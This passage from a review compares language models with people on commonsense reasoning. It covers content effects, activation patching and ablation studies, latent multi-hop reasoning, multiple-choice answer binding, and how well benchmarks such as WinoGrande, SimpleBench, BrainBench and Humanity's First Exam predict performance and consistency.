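Lampinen and colleagues offer two explanations for content effects that do not require models and people to process a problem in the same way. Models may have copied bad inferences from human text, or people and models may both have learned to favour believable conclusions because these are usually true. This preference helps people draw conclusions and helps models predict text.

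Because the syllogisms are new, the model can't simply be repeating wrong answers it has seen, but it may still have learned a general habit of accepting believable conclusions from text by the many people who have that habit. Lampinen and colleagues suggest changing the training data to find out. For example, researchers could remove the bad arguments from the training text but leave in the ordinary facts. If a model trained on that text still accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions, copying could not be the main cause. Researchers could also train a model on only as much text as a person encounters, since models normally see far more.

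A shared error would not prove a shared mechanism, because some problems are harder for any reasoner with limited time or memory. The case for similarity is stronger when a model matches people on several measures that can vary independently, such as which items are hard, which wrong answers are common and which problems take longest. On syllogisms, the same items were hard for models and people, and the models' confidence showed a related pattern. On the card task, both did better when the rules were realistic, but they tended to give different wrong answers.

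Differences from people also need careful interpretation. A low kappa shows that a model's errors are unlike people's, but not that it reasons badly. In the example at the start of this section, a third model that got all 100 questions right would agree with people on the 80 questions they get right. That is the agreement expected by chance, so its kappa would be zero, the same as that of model B, which makes 20 mistakes. Similarly, PaLM 2-L became less like people when it correctly turned over "anxiety" instead of "happiness".

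More recently, Leelawat and Griffin compared models with people on the detective game in *Watson & Holmes*. They revealed the evidence in each case bit by bit and had models and people answer open questions in their own words. An automatic grader, checked against human assessors, marked the answers. Over nine months of 2025, models rose from the bottom quarter of the human range to about the top 5%. Around half of the gain came from steady improvement between releases, and the rest came with models designed to reason at length.

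By then, the best models were outscoring nearly everyone in the comparison group. Yet the features of a case mostly affected models and people alike, with two exceptions. Models did worse on longer cases, in a set that ran from 1,900 to 4,000 words, and reasoning models were better at drawing general conclusions early on, when there was little evidence. This comparison is more detailed than total scores, but it concerns which kinds of case are hard, and models and people can struggle with the same kinds of case and still give different answers.

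## Experiments on the inner workings of models

A model may make the same errors as people for different reasons. Researchers can look for those reasons directly in open models, whose internal numbers anyone can read and change. They alter one part of the computation and check whether the answer changes. This also avoids relying on the model's written reasoning, which may not reflect how it reached its answer.

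A language model passes the tokens of a prompt through a stack of layers, often a few dozen. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between tokens. The numbers a head produces for a given prompt are its activations. After the last layer, the model gives every possible next token a score called a logit and converts these scores into probabilities.

Activation patching means running a model on one prompt while replacing some of its activations with those from another prompt. Suppose a prompt says that the soup is on the table and that Ali turns on the stove, and the model has to choose whether the soup gets colder or warmer. The recorded answer is "colder", because the stove isn't heating the soup. To test one head, a researcher would:

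1. Run the model on this prompt and subtract the logit of "warmer" from the logit of "colder". Say this margin is 2.0.
2. Run the model on a second prompt, in which the soup is on the stove, and save the head's activations.
3. Run the first prompt again, but overwrite the head's activations with the saved ones. Everything the model computes after that point can now change.
4. Measure the margin again. If it is −1.0, the patch has lowered it by 3.0 and the model now answers "warmer".

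The head evidently carried information about where the soup was. Patching in activations from a prompt about stew on the table would test whether the head responds to the type of food. Here are invented results for two heads:

| Change in the second prompt | Should the answer change? | Effect of patching head 1 | Effect of patching head 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Table" becomes "stove" | Yes | 3.0 | 0.2 |
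| "Soup" becomes "stew" | No | 0.5 | 1.8 |

Head 1 responds mainly to the soup's location, which determines the answer, while Head 2 responds mainly to the type of food, which supposedly doesn't matter.

Ablation is simpler, because the researcher sets a head's activations to zero. If the margin then falls from 2.0 to 0.5, the head had been supporting "colder". But a head may never normally produce zeros, so removing it can disrupt unrelated parts of the computation. So researchers also remove the same number of randomly chosen heads to see how much damage any removal would do.

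### Everyday cause and effect

Studdiford and Lupyan used both methods in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, revised in October 2026, to find out why models and people make similar errors about everyday events. They wrote 433 short items in 11 categories, covering changes in the position or state of objects, directions relative to a person, and compass directions. Some items require choosing the outcome of a described event, and others the cause of a given outcome. Each item has two options, so guessing would score 50%.

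The study analysed answers from 142 people, who took the test online in January 2025, and from 46 models, 36 of which had alignment training. People averaged 71%. Google's gemma-4-31b did about as well, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 90% and GPT-5.2 scored 87%.

The smaller model, gemma-4-12b, most resembled people, although it scored only 61%. The table compares people's accuracy in eight of the categories with the model's average margin in favour of the recorded answer.

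| Category | People's accuracy | gemma-4-12b's margin |
|---|---|---|
| An action changes an object's state | 92% | 15.7 |
| An action moves an object | 88% | 12.0 |
| An action leaves an object's state unchanged | 79% | 2.7 |
| Front, back, left or right of a distant place | 75% | 4.5 |
| An action leaves an object where it was | 70% | −1.0 |
| Front, back, left or right of a nearby object | 67% | 1.3 |
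| Compass direction of a distant place | 64% | −2.5 |
| Compass direction of a nearby object | 58% | −7.3 |

The correlation across all 11 categories was 0.89 when outcome and cause questions were counted separately. This is a best case, since the researchers chose gemma-4-12b for its close fit. The match was looser for individual items within a category. Still, the relationship held across the open models, and neither the frequency of the word sequences nor their predictability explained it. DeepSeek-R1 also tended to write longer reasoning on items people found harder.

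Some of the errors are striking because people clearly had the relevant knowledge:

| Item | Recorded answer | People who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Soup is on the stove and Ali turns the stove on | The soup gets warmer | 85% |
| Soup is on the table and Ali turns the stove on | The soup gets colder | 31% |
| Soup got colder after Ali turned the stove on; where was it? | On the table | 95% |
| Ali pushes on a wagon from behind | It moves | 100% |
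| Ali pushes on a wagon while in it | It doesn't move | 25% |

Not all of these results held for models. Gemma 3 27B answered the question about soup on the table incorrectly in both the outcome and the cause version, whereas people got the cause version right.

To check that people weren't just guessing, Studdiford and Lupyan tested a second group (70 people according to the main text, 49 according to the methods section) and repeated the questions that each person had missed. People who had missed a question the first time were more likely to miss it again, by a factor of 3.84. It is unclear what they were compared with, because the methods mention repeating only missed questions. Some people also wrote justifications for their wrong answers, which suggests that many errors were not slips of attention.

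A further experiment changed only one noun in each of six scenarios, using 16 nouns per scenario. When told that Ali turned on the stove, 79% of people said that coffee on the table would get colder, but fewer than 1% said the same of stew. People were also twice as likely to think that knocking over an empty teapot would wet the table as that knocking over an empty jar would. Gemma-4-12b's margins varied with the noun even more than people's answers did, and the two correlated at 0.40. The experiment found these content effects in ordinary situations, whereas earlier studies had found them in logic problems.

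### Removing heads that respond to content

Studdiford and Lupyan then sorted each model's attention heads as in the soup example. They wrote 2,730 contrast pairs, about six for each item. Half changed something that should alter the answer, such as "north of" to "south of", and half changed something that should not, such as a painting to a mountain. For each head, they averaged the effect of each type of change:

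abstraction score = average drop in the margin after patching from a prompt with a different correct answer

content score = average drop in the margin after patching from a prompt with the same correct answer

They called heads content-sensitive if the content score was much higher than the abstraction score, and abstraction-sensitive if it was much lower. Patching every head in 15 models would have taken too long, so they estimated the effects from what each head adds directly to the final logits. They report that a similar estimate for ablation agreed closely with the effect of actually removing heads.

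The activations of content-sensitive heads predicted people's accuracy on new items better than those of abstraction-sensitive heads did. Much of that advantage came from differences between categories. After controlling for category, type of question and word statistics, the content-sensitive heads explained at most five percentage points more of the variation.

The removal experiment is more informative because it tests cause and effect. Studdiford and Lupyan removed increasing numbers of heads, up to half the model's total, and measured how well the remaining model's margins correlated with people's accuracy. The table shows how much lower the correlation was, on average, after removing content-sensitive heads than after removing other heads.

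| Compared with removing | gemma-4-12b | 15 models together | gemma-4-12b, changed nouns only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random heads | 0.21 lower | 0.12 lower | 0.61 lower |
| Abstraction-sensitive heads | 0.20 lower | 0.14 lower | 0.45 lower |

On the original items, removing abstraction-sensitive heads hurt the match with people about as little as removing random ones.

Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that people and models both rely heavily on pattern matching when they reason about everyday events. They use the term to mean that the whole situation, with all its details, triggers a response. An abstract world model would instead apply the same causal rule whatever the objects were. They think pattern matching is useful because details usually matter in everyday life. They do not claim that people or models lack abstract world models.

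### How well the conclusion holds up

Some of the shared errors may be mistakes in the recorded answers. In one item, Milwaukee is south of Mark, and Mark travels until he is northeast of Milwaukee. He must have gone east, but the recorded answer is west, so the 73% of people who chose east were marked wrong. In another, a painting is on Ali's left and someone moves it left, but the recorded answer puts it on Ali's right. A few mistakes like these would barely affect an average over 433 items.

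In the stew item, the type of food may matter. Coffee on a table is usually hot and cooling down. A story about stew and a stove suggests cooking, and food that has just come out of the fridge warms up on a table. The more than 99% of people who chose "warmer" probably imagined a different scene from the one the researchers intended. Filling in such details is a normal part of common sense. Studdiford and Lupyan would call it pattern matching, since their definition includes background knowledge about the objects involved, but others could call it reasoning from plausible assumptions. Answers to the teapot item are harder to defend this way, because the teapot is explicitly empty.

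The removal results for changed nouns are also less surprising than they look. The 16 items in a scenario differ by only one noun, so a model that lost all information about that noun would treat them alike, and its margins could not follow the differences in people's accuracy. Removing the heads that respond to nouns should therefore weaken the match between margins and accuracy whether the model had been using the nouns for crude association or for sensible inferences about stew.

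A correlation reflects only differences between items. Suppose a model applied an abstract rule equally well to every item, and removing that rule lowered every margin by 5. The model would get many more items wrong, but its correlation with people would stay the same. So the small effect on the correlation of removing abstraction-sensitive heads does not show that they contribute little to correct answers.

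Across the 15 models, removing content-sensitive heads lowered both the match with people and the average margin in favour of the recorded answers more than removing random heads did. In gemma-4-12b, it also reduced the match with people more than random removal did, but left the model with a higher average margin. The gemma result suggests that the model's content-sensitive heads help determine which items it gets wrong, but is weaker evidence of how it gets the others right.

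Part of the difference may also come from where the heads are rather than what they respond to. Content-sensitive heads tend to be in earlier layers, where damage can affect everything that follows, while the random heads came from throughout the model. The paper does not describe a comparison with random heads from the same layers.

The study found attention heads that respond to abstract relations, so these models represent more than surface details. It could not examine the strongest models, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-R1, in the same way because it used them only through an online service. Those two resembled people less because they avoided many of the errors people made. Studdiford and Lupyan suspect that later training helped the two models form abstractions suited to each task. DeepSeek has published R1's weights, so researchers with enough computing power could test this guess.

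The evidence about people is also only behavioural, because researchers can't patch activations in a human brain. The study makes a good case that models and people are sensitive to the same details, but it doesn't establish that they share a mechanism.

### Steps that a model does not write down

Researchers can also look for reasoning inside a model by using two-step factual questions, because the unstated middle step has a known answer. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model could first identify John Lennon and then recall Yoko Ono. If it reasons this way, a representation of Lennon should appear in its activations even though the prompt doesn't name him.

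Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, used a prompt about the mother of the singer of "Superstition" to test whether models first recall Stevie Wonder and then use what they know about his mother. For the first step, they checked whether the model recalled Wonder more strongly with this prompt than with one describing someone else. For the second, they tested whether strengthening that recall helped the model use its knowledge of his mother. For some types of question, over 80% of prompts showed signs of both steps. On average, though, the evidence was strong only for the first step. Larger models were better at the first step but not at the second.

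*Hopping Too Late* (2024) offers an explanation. It found that models identify Lennon in early layers and look up his spouse in later ones. If the first step finishes too late, the remaining layers may no longer hold the fact needed for the second. To test this, the researchers put a representation from a later layer back into an earlier one, giving the model another chance to use it. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this research, reports that the method corrected some of the errors, which suggests the models had both facts but could not always combine them in time. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) likewise describes evidence that models often retrieve the middle step but don't use it in later layers.

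A model can answer correctly without taking both steps. One test question asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The answer is the United States, which a model might choose only because it associates Johansson with that country. Pan and colleagues report that accuracy fell to nearly a third when researchers removed questions with such direct associations. The middle step was present in the models' activations when they reasoned properly, but not when they used a shortcut.

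That drop is strong evidence that ordinary two-step tests overstate reasoning, but some correct answers remain that the known shortcuts don't explain. Even when the middle step appears, its role can be unclear. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) notes that a model might work through the steps separately or have stored the combined relation, such as "spouse of the performer", as a single unit.

If facts are invented, a model can't have seen the two ends of the chain together, so it can't rely on a direct association between them. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) trained models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts. Without writing out the steps, the models could combine an invented fact with a real one, which is good evidence of hidden reasoning, but they couldn't combine two invented facts. They may have failed partly because of how they learned the facts,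 since facts from a short period of extra training seem harder to combine than facts from pretraining.

### Hidden steps in newer models

Recent aligned models do much better. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026) tested models on questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. A model had to find the age, 86, and then the element, radon, and answer immediately without written reasoning. Greenblatt designed the questions so that always giving the most common answer would score below 5%, and chose facts with no obvious direct association.

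| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

No model did much better than chance with four steps. The scores for Claude and Gemini come from prompts that added the numbers 1 to 300 after the question. Without these numbers, Gemini scored 46% on two steps and Claude 17%. The numbers contain no information about Tesla or radon, so the extra tokens probably helped by letting the models do more computation. More computation would help little if a model simply associated the question with an answer.

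These tests did not look inside the models. The Gemini result is also less certain because its developers provide no way to turn its reasoning off. Greenblatt used a workaround and counted any answer that came with visible reasoning as wrong, but some hidden reasoning could have gone undetected. Still, Claude Opus 4 did far better than GPT-4 too, so the improvement does not depend on Gemini alone.

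Greenblatt also asked models for the sum of uranium's atomic number and the age at which Euler died, a question that the researcher Leo Gao posed in January 2023 and expected future models to struggle with. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro answered correctly all 128 times. They may have memorised the answer, but they also got 86% and 89% of similar new questions right. Adding two facts is easier than following a chain of facts, because the model can recall both at once.

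Models seem to learn this ability slowly from predicting text. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) trained base models with up to 8 billion parameters on as much as a trillion tokens. They answered one-step questions about a person's birth year correctly at least 99% of the time. When the question went through a second person, only the largest standard models reached about 50%, and most of the others were close to guessing. Adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of the advantage. The leading aligned models are probably far larger and differ in many other ways, so the contrast does not show that alignment training created their ability.

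*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026) provides more direct evidence from Claude. It uses a new technique to identify which ideas the model is ready to put into words at each point. These ideas could serve as intermediate steps in reasoning that the model did not write out, and the model could use them in many different later computations. *A global workspace in language models* (Anthropic, 2026) compares them with the small share of brain activity that people can describe and control. The comparison concerns what this activity does and does not imply that brains and language models work alike.

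Written reasoning adds little on commonsense tasks, so the steps a model takes internally matter there. Pan and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 benchmarks in which writing out the steps helped mainly with mathematics and formal logic. The results on factual questions show that a model can take real intermediate steps before it writes anything, although it may use a direct association whenever one is available.

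### How a model turns its choice into a letter

In a multiple-choice test, a model has to choose an option and connect it to the right letter. A wrong letter could come from an error in either step.

In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) separated these stages in two small aligned models, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-8B. They used 2,365 easy science questions and 100 trivial ones, which state an object's colour and then ask for it. For each question, they trained probes, simple classifiers that predict a particular fact from a model's activations. They then shuffled the letters but kept the options in the same order, so the first option might be labelled C.

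| Point in the prompt | Can the probe find the position of the chosen option? | Can it find the letter? |
|---|---|---|
| Just after the last option | Yes, in the middle layers | No |
| Just before the answer | Not in the final layers | Yes, in the later layers |

The models therefore seem to pick an option by its content or position first and find its letter afterwards.

A probe can detect information that the model never uses, so Wong and colleagues also tried patching. They ran each model on an original prompt and on a changed one with a different correct letter, then copied part of the original activations into the changed run. They measured how far this restored the original answer, using the logit of its letter:

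share restored = (patched logit − changed logit) ÷ (original logit − changed logit)

If the logit was 10 originally, 4 after the change and 7 after patching, the patch restored half the difference. Patching just after the last option restored almost nothing. Patching at the opening bracket right before the answer restored the full difference and sometimes overshot. So the information present just after the last option did not directly set the answer letter, although the model may have used it to produce the information that did.

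The stages are not completely separate. In another test, Wong and colleagues patched only a signal for whether each option was correct. In Llama, with the letters moved, this restored 87% of the difference when they matched options by letter and none of it when they matched them by content. In Qwen, the figures were 45% and 5%. So some information tied to the letters is already present while the model is reading the options.

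Other studies have identified attention heads that may do this. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) describes "correct letter heads" in DeepMind's Chinchilla, which find the letter for an option the model has already chosen. They worked less well with labels other than A, B, C and D. The "decision heads" in *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) act earlier and mainly use the text of the options. *Listening to the Wise Few* (2024) reads a model's choice directly from heads that select an option, which can recover the correct answer when the model's output is wrong.

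These findings suggest that a letter-based score can underestimate a weak model's knowledge. A failure to find the right letter might explain why some small models keep answering "A" when the options change order, though Wong and colleagues did not test for that bias.

These experiments are weaker evidence against label matching. A model that always picked the longest option would also settle on an option before finding its letter, and a probe could detect its choice just as early. To distinguish such a model from one that reasons, researchers would need to change a fact in the question, leave the options alone, and find out which attention heads change the choice. Studdiford and Lupyan's contrasts between north and south come close to this, and some heads responded to the change.

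## Scores across many models and many easy tasks

If a model answers WinoGrande questions by working out what is going on in each sentence, it should also do well on other tasks that need the same ability. Its score should predict little about its performance on those tasks if it relies on cues peculiar to WinoGrande. Researchers can check this without looking inside any model, by giving many models the same tests and seeing whether the models that score highest on one also score highest on the others. Psychologists say a test has criterion validity if its scores predict performance on something outside the test.

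Gevers and Daelemans measured this in August 2026 with 23 open models of 1 to 72 billion parameters. The models came from six families: Llama 3, Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5, Mistral, OPT and Pythia. The nine OPT and Pythia models are base models, and the other 14 have had alignment training. Each model took WinoGrande, HellaSwag, Social IQa and PIQA, a revised version of each, and these eight other tasks:

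| Task | What the model has to work out | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| False Beliefs | What a character believes after the facts have changed | about 192 |
| TRIP | Which everyday story is physically possible | about 100 |
| TimeDial | Which time or duration fits a conversation | 60 |
| Presupposition | What a sentence takes for granted | about 201 |
| Implicature | What a sentence suggests without stating it | about 121 |
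| Indirect Requests | Whether a remark is really a request | about 64 |
| SARC7 | What kind of sarcasm a speaker is using | about 100 |
| CEI | What a speaker feels or means in a social situation | 31 |

All of these require background knowledge that the text leaves out. In a typical false-belief story, someone puts a book in a drawer and leaves the room, and then someone else moves the book. The model has to say where the first person will look for it.

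### Comparing two rankings

Gevers and Daelemans compared the order of the models on different tests, using Spearman's rank correlation. It equals 1 if two tests put the models in the same order, −1 if they put them in opposite orders, and about 0 if the orders have nothing to do with each other. Here are six invented models:

| Model | Size | Rank on benchmark | Rank on other task |
|---|---|---|---|
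| A | Large | 1 | 2 |
| B | Large | 2 | 1 |
| C | Large | 3 | 3 |
| D | Small | 4 | 5 |
| E | Small | 5 | 6 |
| F | Small | 6 | 4 |

For n models with no ties, the formula is:

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

The squared differences add up to 8, so the correlation is 1 − 48 ÷ 210, or 0.77. It is this high because the large models take the top three places on both the benchmark and the task, so it isn't good evidence that the two need the same ability. Among the large models, a better rank on the benchmark goes with a slightly better rank on the task, but among the small ones it goes with a slightly worse rank. These tendencies cancel out, so the benchmark doesn't help predict a model's rank on the task once its size is known.

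To account for this, Gevers and Daelemans also calculated partial correlations. They estimated each model's rank on both tests from its size, family and general ability, then correlated the differences between the actual and estimated ranks on the two tests. In the invented example, these differences have a correlation of zero. They measured general ability with three tests that need little common sense: one on grammar, one on mathematics and formal logic, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

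### What the commonsense scores predicted

Before any controls, the commonsense benchmarks clearly predicted performance on two of the eight tasks, False Beliefs and TRIP. They also predicted accuracy on SARC7, but less consistently on a second measure. On Implicature, models with higher benchmark scores tended to do worse on that second measure.

Averaged over all eight tasks, the correlations ranged from 0.25 for WinoWhat to 0.38 for PIQA. A model's rank on a benchmark typically differed from its rank on a task by about six places. If the rankings were unrelated, the average difference among 23 models would be 7.7 places, so ranking models by benchmark was only a little better than ranking them at random. A developer who used one of the benchmarks to choose the three best models for a given task would, on average, have picked about one of the actual top three.

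None of the partial correlations remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. With 64 pairs of benchmark and task, about three would look significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold, so the correction sets a stricter threshold for each. Gevers and Daelemans treat this result as a lack of evidence and do not conclude that the benchmarks measure only general ability. Controlling for family means comparing models mostly with others in the same family, and Mistral had only two models in the study. Within a family, size probably determines most of the ranking, which leaves little variation for a commonsense score to explain.

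A different analysis was more favourable. The researchers fitted a simple statistical model to five families of language models and used it to predict the scores of the sixth, first from size and general ability alone, then with commonsense scores added. They measured accuracy with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions as accurate as giving every model the average score, and negative for worse predictions.

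| Task | Size and general ability | With commonsense scores added |
|---|---|---|
| False Beliefs | −0.28 | 0.48 |
| TRIP | 0.04 | 0.45 |

So WinoGrande and the other benchmarks contain information that carries over to new families, at least for these two tasks. The gains were smaller for Presupposition and appeared on only one measure for three other tasks. Predictions for CEI and SARC7 were worse than using the average.

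The information may not be about common sense. Many models of this size probably guess on graduate-level science and college mathematics, so an easier test on any subject would probably reveal more about which model is generally better. The mathematics and logic questions predicted False Beliefs scores on their own, so general ability seems to account for part of the link. TRIP also resembles HellaSwag and PIQA in form, as Gevers and Daelemans note, since all three involve choosing the more plausible of several everyday events.

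Gevers and Daelemans found little sign that benchmarks measure the separate abilities in their names. If Social IQa measured a distinct social ability, it should predict tasks about beliefs and feelings better than tasks about physical events. But overall, benchmarks correlated less with tasks from their own area than with tasks from other areas. A high score on Social IQa is therefore weak evidence of a distinct social ability.

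### Repaired benchmarks

Three of the four revised benchmarks ranked the models much as the originals did and predicted the other tasks no better. WinoWhat, a paraphrased version of WinoGrande, changed the ranking but predicted the other tasks less well. WinoGrande's correlation with False Beliefs was 0.883, compared with 0.351 for WinoWhat.

This is some evidence against the view that WinoGrande scores mostly reflect tricks tied to its wording. If they did, scores on WinoWhat, which rewords the questions, should have better predicted performance on a different task. However, WinoWhat also changed which words the researchers scored, which could have added noise. The HellaSwag result could have arisen because the cleaning that produced GoldenSwag left the main problem in place. By Balepur and colleagues' stricter count, GoldenSwag had about as many questions with shortcuts as HellaSwag.

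A benchmark can have many flaws and still rank models correctly, as long as the flaws raise every model's score by about the same amount. Fixing them matters more for measuring how much a model can do than for comparing models.

Some tasks have so few questions that their weak correlations are hard to interpret. A model that would get 60% right in the long run will often score about nine points higher or lower on the 31 CEI questions, and errors of that size can substantially reorder a ranking of 23 models. On the 192 False Beliefs questions, the typical error is under four points. But Presupposition, the largest task, also correlated only weakly with the benchmarks, so noise cannot fully explain the weak correlations.

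Gevers and Daelemans used log-likelihood scoring throughout. The newest models in their study date from 2024, and none of the strongest commercial models were included. Those models now do so well on the old benchmarks that a ranking would show little difference between them. Researchers have had to look for harder questions or check whether models get the easy ones right every time.

### Questions designed to trip up strong models

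SimpleBench contains trick questions and questions about space, time and social situations. Its developers give a human baseline of 83.7%. In mid-November 2026, the best model on their page was Anthropic's Claude Fable, at 81.9%.

The difference of 1.8 points amounts to about four questions. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*, a description of the test, there are 213 questions with six options each, and the human baseline comes from nine people who answered only some of them. If individual scores typically varied by ten points, an average over nine people could easily be off by three, so we can't tell from these numbers whether people or Claude Fable would do better on the full test. The developers also chose questions that were hard for models and fairly easy for people, so even a large gap would not show that people are better at everyday reasoning in general.

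Each model's SimpleBench score is an average over five runs, so it does not show how consistent the model is. A model that scores 80% may answer the same 80% of the questions correctly every time, or it may answer each question correctly in four of the five runs. The first pattern suggests that the model cannot handle particular questions, and the second suggests occasional slips.

Tang (2026), in *BrainBench*, reported steadiness as well as accuracy. Tang sorted 100 short questions into 20 categories, each with its own trap. One question is whether to walk or drive to a rental agency across the street to return a car. Another is whether to google the fix for a broken internet connection or call the provider. The models answered in their own words, and an AI judge compared the answers with the recorded ones. These are the results for four of the eight models:

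| Model | Answers right | Questions right on every run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking | 80.3% | 74% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.3% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4 with extended thinking | 74.0% | 64% |
| GPT-4o | 39.7% | 27% |

Tang describes ten runs per question, but the tables show 300 answers to 100 questions, which would be three runs. Anthropic and OpenAI have both released stronger models since Tang published the study in March 2026, so 80.3% no longer indicates the best that models can do.

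Most of Claude Opus 4.6's errors were not random slips. It answered the same 100 questions three times and was right in 241 of 300 attempts, or 80.3%. If it had had an 80.3% chance of getting each question right on each run, it would have been right all three times on about 52 questions, but it was right all three times on 74. On the other 26, it was right in only 19 of 78 attempts, so it must have missed at least seven of them every time. Claude Haiku 4.5 was less consistent. On the 42 questions it missed at least once, it was right in 49 of 126 attempts.

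A repeated error may reflect a shortcut or a bad question. All eight models got three BrainBench questions wrong on every run. Tang regards these as shared blind spots, but the study had no human comparison group, so some of them could equally be questions whose recorded answers people would dispute.

The evidence that models use a shortcut is strongest for questions like the rental car one, where something has to be at the destination. GPT-4o got none of them right on any run. Guessing between walking and driving would be right half the time, so the eight models' average of 40% in this category is below chance, although Tang describes it as near chance. GPT-4o's score of zero means that something biased it towards the wrong answer. The short distance is the likely cause, given how distance affected the open models in Li, Zhang and colleagues' car wash experiment.

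Tang's Chinese translation makes it less likely that English phrasing caused the errors. Average accuracy fell only from 66.6% to 64.0%, and accuracy for Claude Opus 4.6 without extended thinking rose by six points. But the translation kept each trap in place, and BrainBench has no versions of its questions with the trap removed, so it can't show whether the models would then stop making the error. A model could therefore do well on it by distrusting the obvious option, as Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes seemed to do in Li, Zhang and colleagues' paired questions.

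Tang also reports that extended thinking helped in some categories and hurt in others, which he calls an overthinking paradox. GPT-5.4, for example, lost 27 points on questions about naive physics. Each category has only five questions, or 15 answers, so this loss is only four answers. Overall, the two models each gained about three points, a small change that gives little reason to think that longer reasoning either solves these questions or makes models worse at answering them.

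### Right once and right every time

In November 2026, Google DeepMind released *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that directly rewards consistency. It tested 18 models on 544 simple prompts, grouped into 136 families of four. The top five models got 96% to 98% of the prompts right on a single attempt. On the stricter measure, which covers repeated attempts at whole families, they scored between 80.5% and 92.4%, with an average of 85.8%.

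Faisal (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that each family has a seed question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic. A model passes a family only if it answers all four prompts correctly on four attempts each, so one wrong answer out of 16 is a fail.

Even a very accurate model can do badly on such a measure, depending on how its errors fall. Suppose a model gets 97% of prompts right on a single attempt:

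| How its errors fall | Families passed |
|---|---|
| At random, on any attempt at any prompt | 0.97¹⁶, or 61% |
| On the same 3% of prompts every time, scattered among the families | 0.97⁴, or 89% |
| On the same 3% of prompts every time, filling whole families | 97% |

The top five models averaged about 97% on single attempts and passed 85.8% of families, compared with the 61% expected if their errors were random. The best of them, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, got 97.8% of prompts right and passed 92.4% of families, compared with an expected 70%. So the errors cluster on a minority of prompts or families, and each model is almost perfectly consistent on most of the exam. Models rarely fail a family completely, since the top five solved every family at least once.

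Weaker models did much worse on the family measure, with scores as low as 18.6%. But the 12 models that Kelly and colleagues highlight, including the weakest, each solved at least 98.5% of families at least once. A test that gave credit for one success in several attempts would have made these models look nearly equal.

The exam does not show that people are steadier than models. Faisal reports that the human raters who checked the seed questions averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, below the top five models, but nobody asked them to answer 16 related prompts. If their errors were independent, people at that level would get all four prompts in a family right only 68% of the time, even with one attempt at each. People's errors probably cluster too, so the true figure may be higher, but someone would have to measure it before concluding that models' unsteadiness differs from people's.

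Selection also affects the scores. When Kelly and colleagues wrote the seed questions in May and June 2026, they kept a question only if at least one of five strong models got it wrong at least once in four attempts, and only if the failure would look absurd to people. A model's error rate on the exam is therefore probably higher than its error rate on easy questions in general. The filter could also let in questions with no special difficulty. With 20 attempts per question, five models that each erred at random 1% of the time would fail about 18% of candidate questions at least once.

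Very little of the exam concerns common sense. Four of the 136 families, or 16 prompts, cover commonsense and physical reasoning, and another two families cover cause and effect. A model that failed all four commonsense families would lose less than three points. By contrast, 316 prompts include an image. In one, the model has to list the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Visual errors made up 73% of all wrong answers. The main types, according to Rojas (2026) in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, were misjudging a position, direction or path in an image (31%) and miscounting objects (23%).

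### Telling a shortcut from a lapse

A model that misreads the third letter of a neon sign has probably failed to process the image properly, rather than relied on a cue about which answers tend to be correct. Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning time helped much less with visual prompts than with text and symbols, which is consistent with the model never getting the information it needed from the image. Such errors may recur on every run, so consistency alone does not show that a model is using a shortcut. They also have little bearing on whether a model is matching labels when it reads about a trophy and a suitcase.

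Lapses are errors that a model makes on some runs of a prompt but not others. Random token sampling can cause them even when the model handles the question the same way each time, as in the earlier example of the slamming door. Sampling may explain some of Claude Haiku 4.5's inconsistent answers on BrainBench.

But a shortcut can also produce inconsistent answers, which an observer could mistake for carelessness. If a model weighs distance against the purpose of the trip, as most of the open models did in the car wash experiment, and the two nearly balance, its answer will be "walk" on some runs and "drive" on others.

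Changing the suspected cue would separate the errors it causes from random slips. If a model sometimes recommends walking to return a rental car across the street, researchers could put the agency ten kilometres away and run the question again many times. Errors caused by the short distance should disappear, while random slips should continue at about the same rate. They would also need a counterpart to the gift card question, in which the person can walk. The families in Humanity's First Exam come close to this design, but their variations keep the logic of the seed question. BrainBench repeats each question without varying it, and Li, Zhang and colleagues varied their questions but concentrated on whether the answer changed. A study of common sense that combined many runs with paired questions would therefore add something these benchmarks lack.
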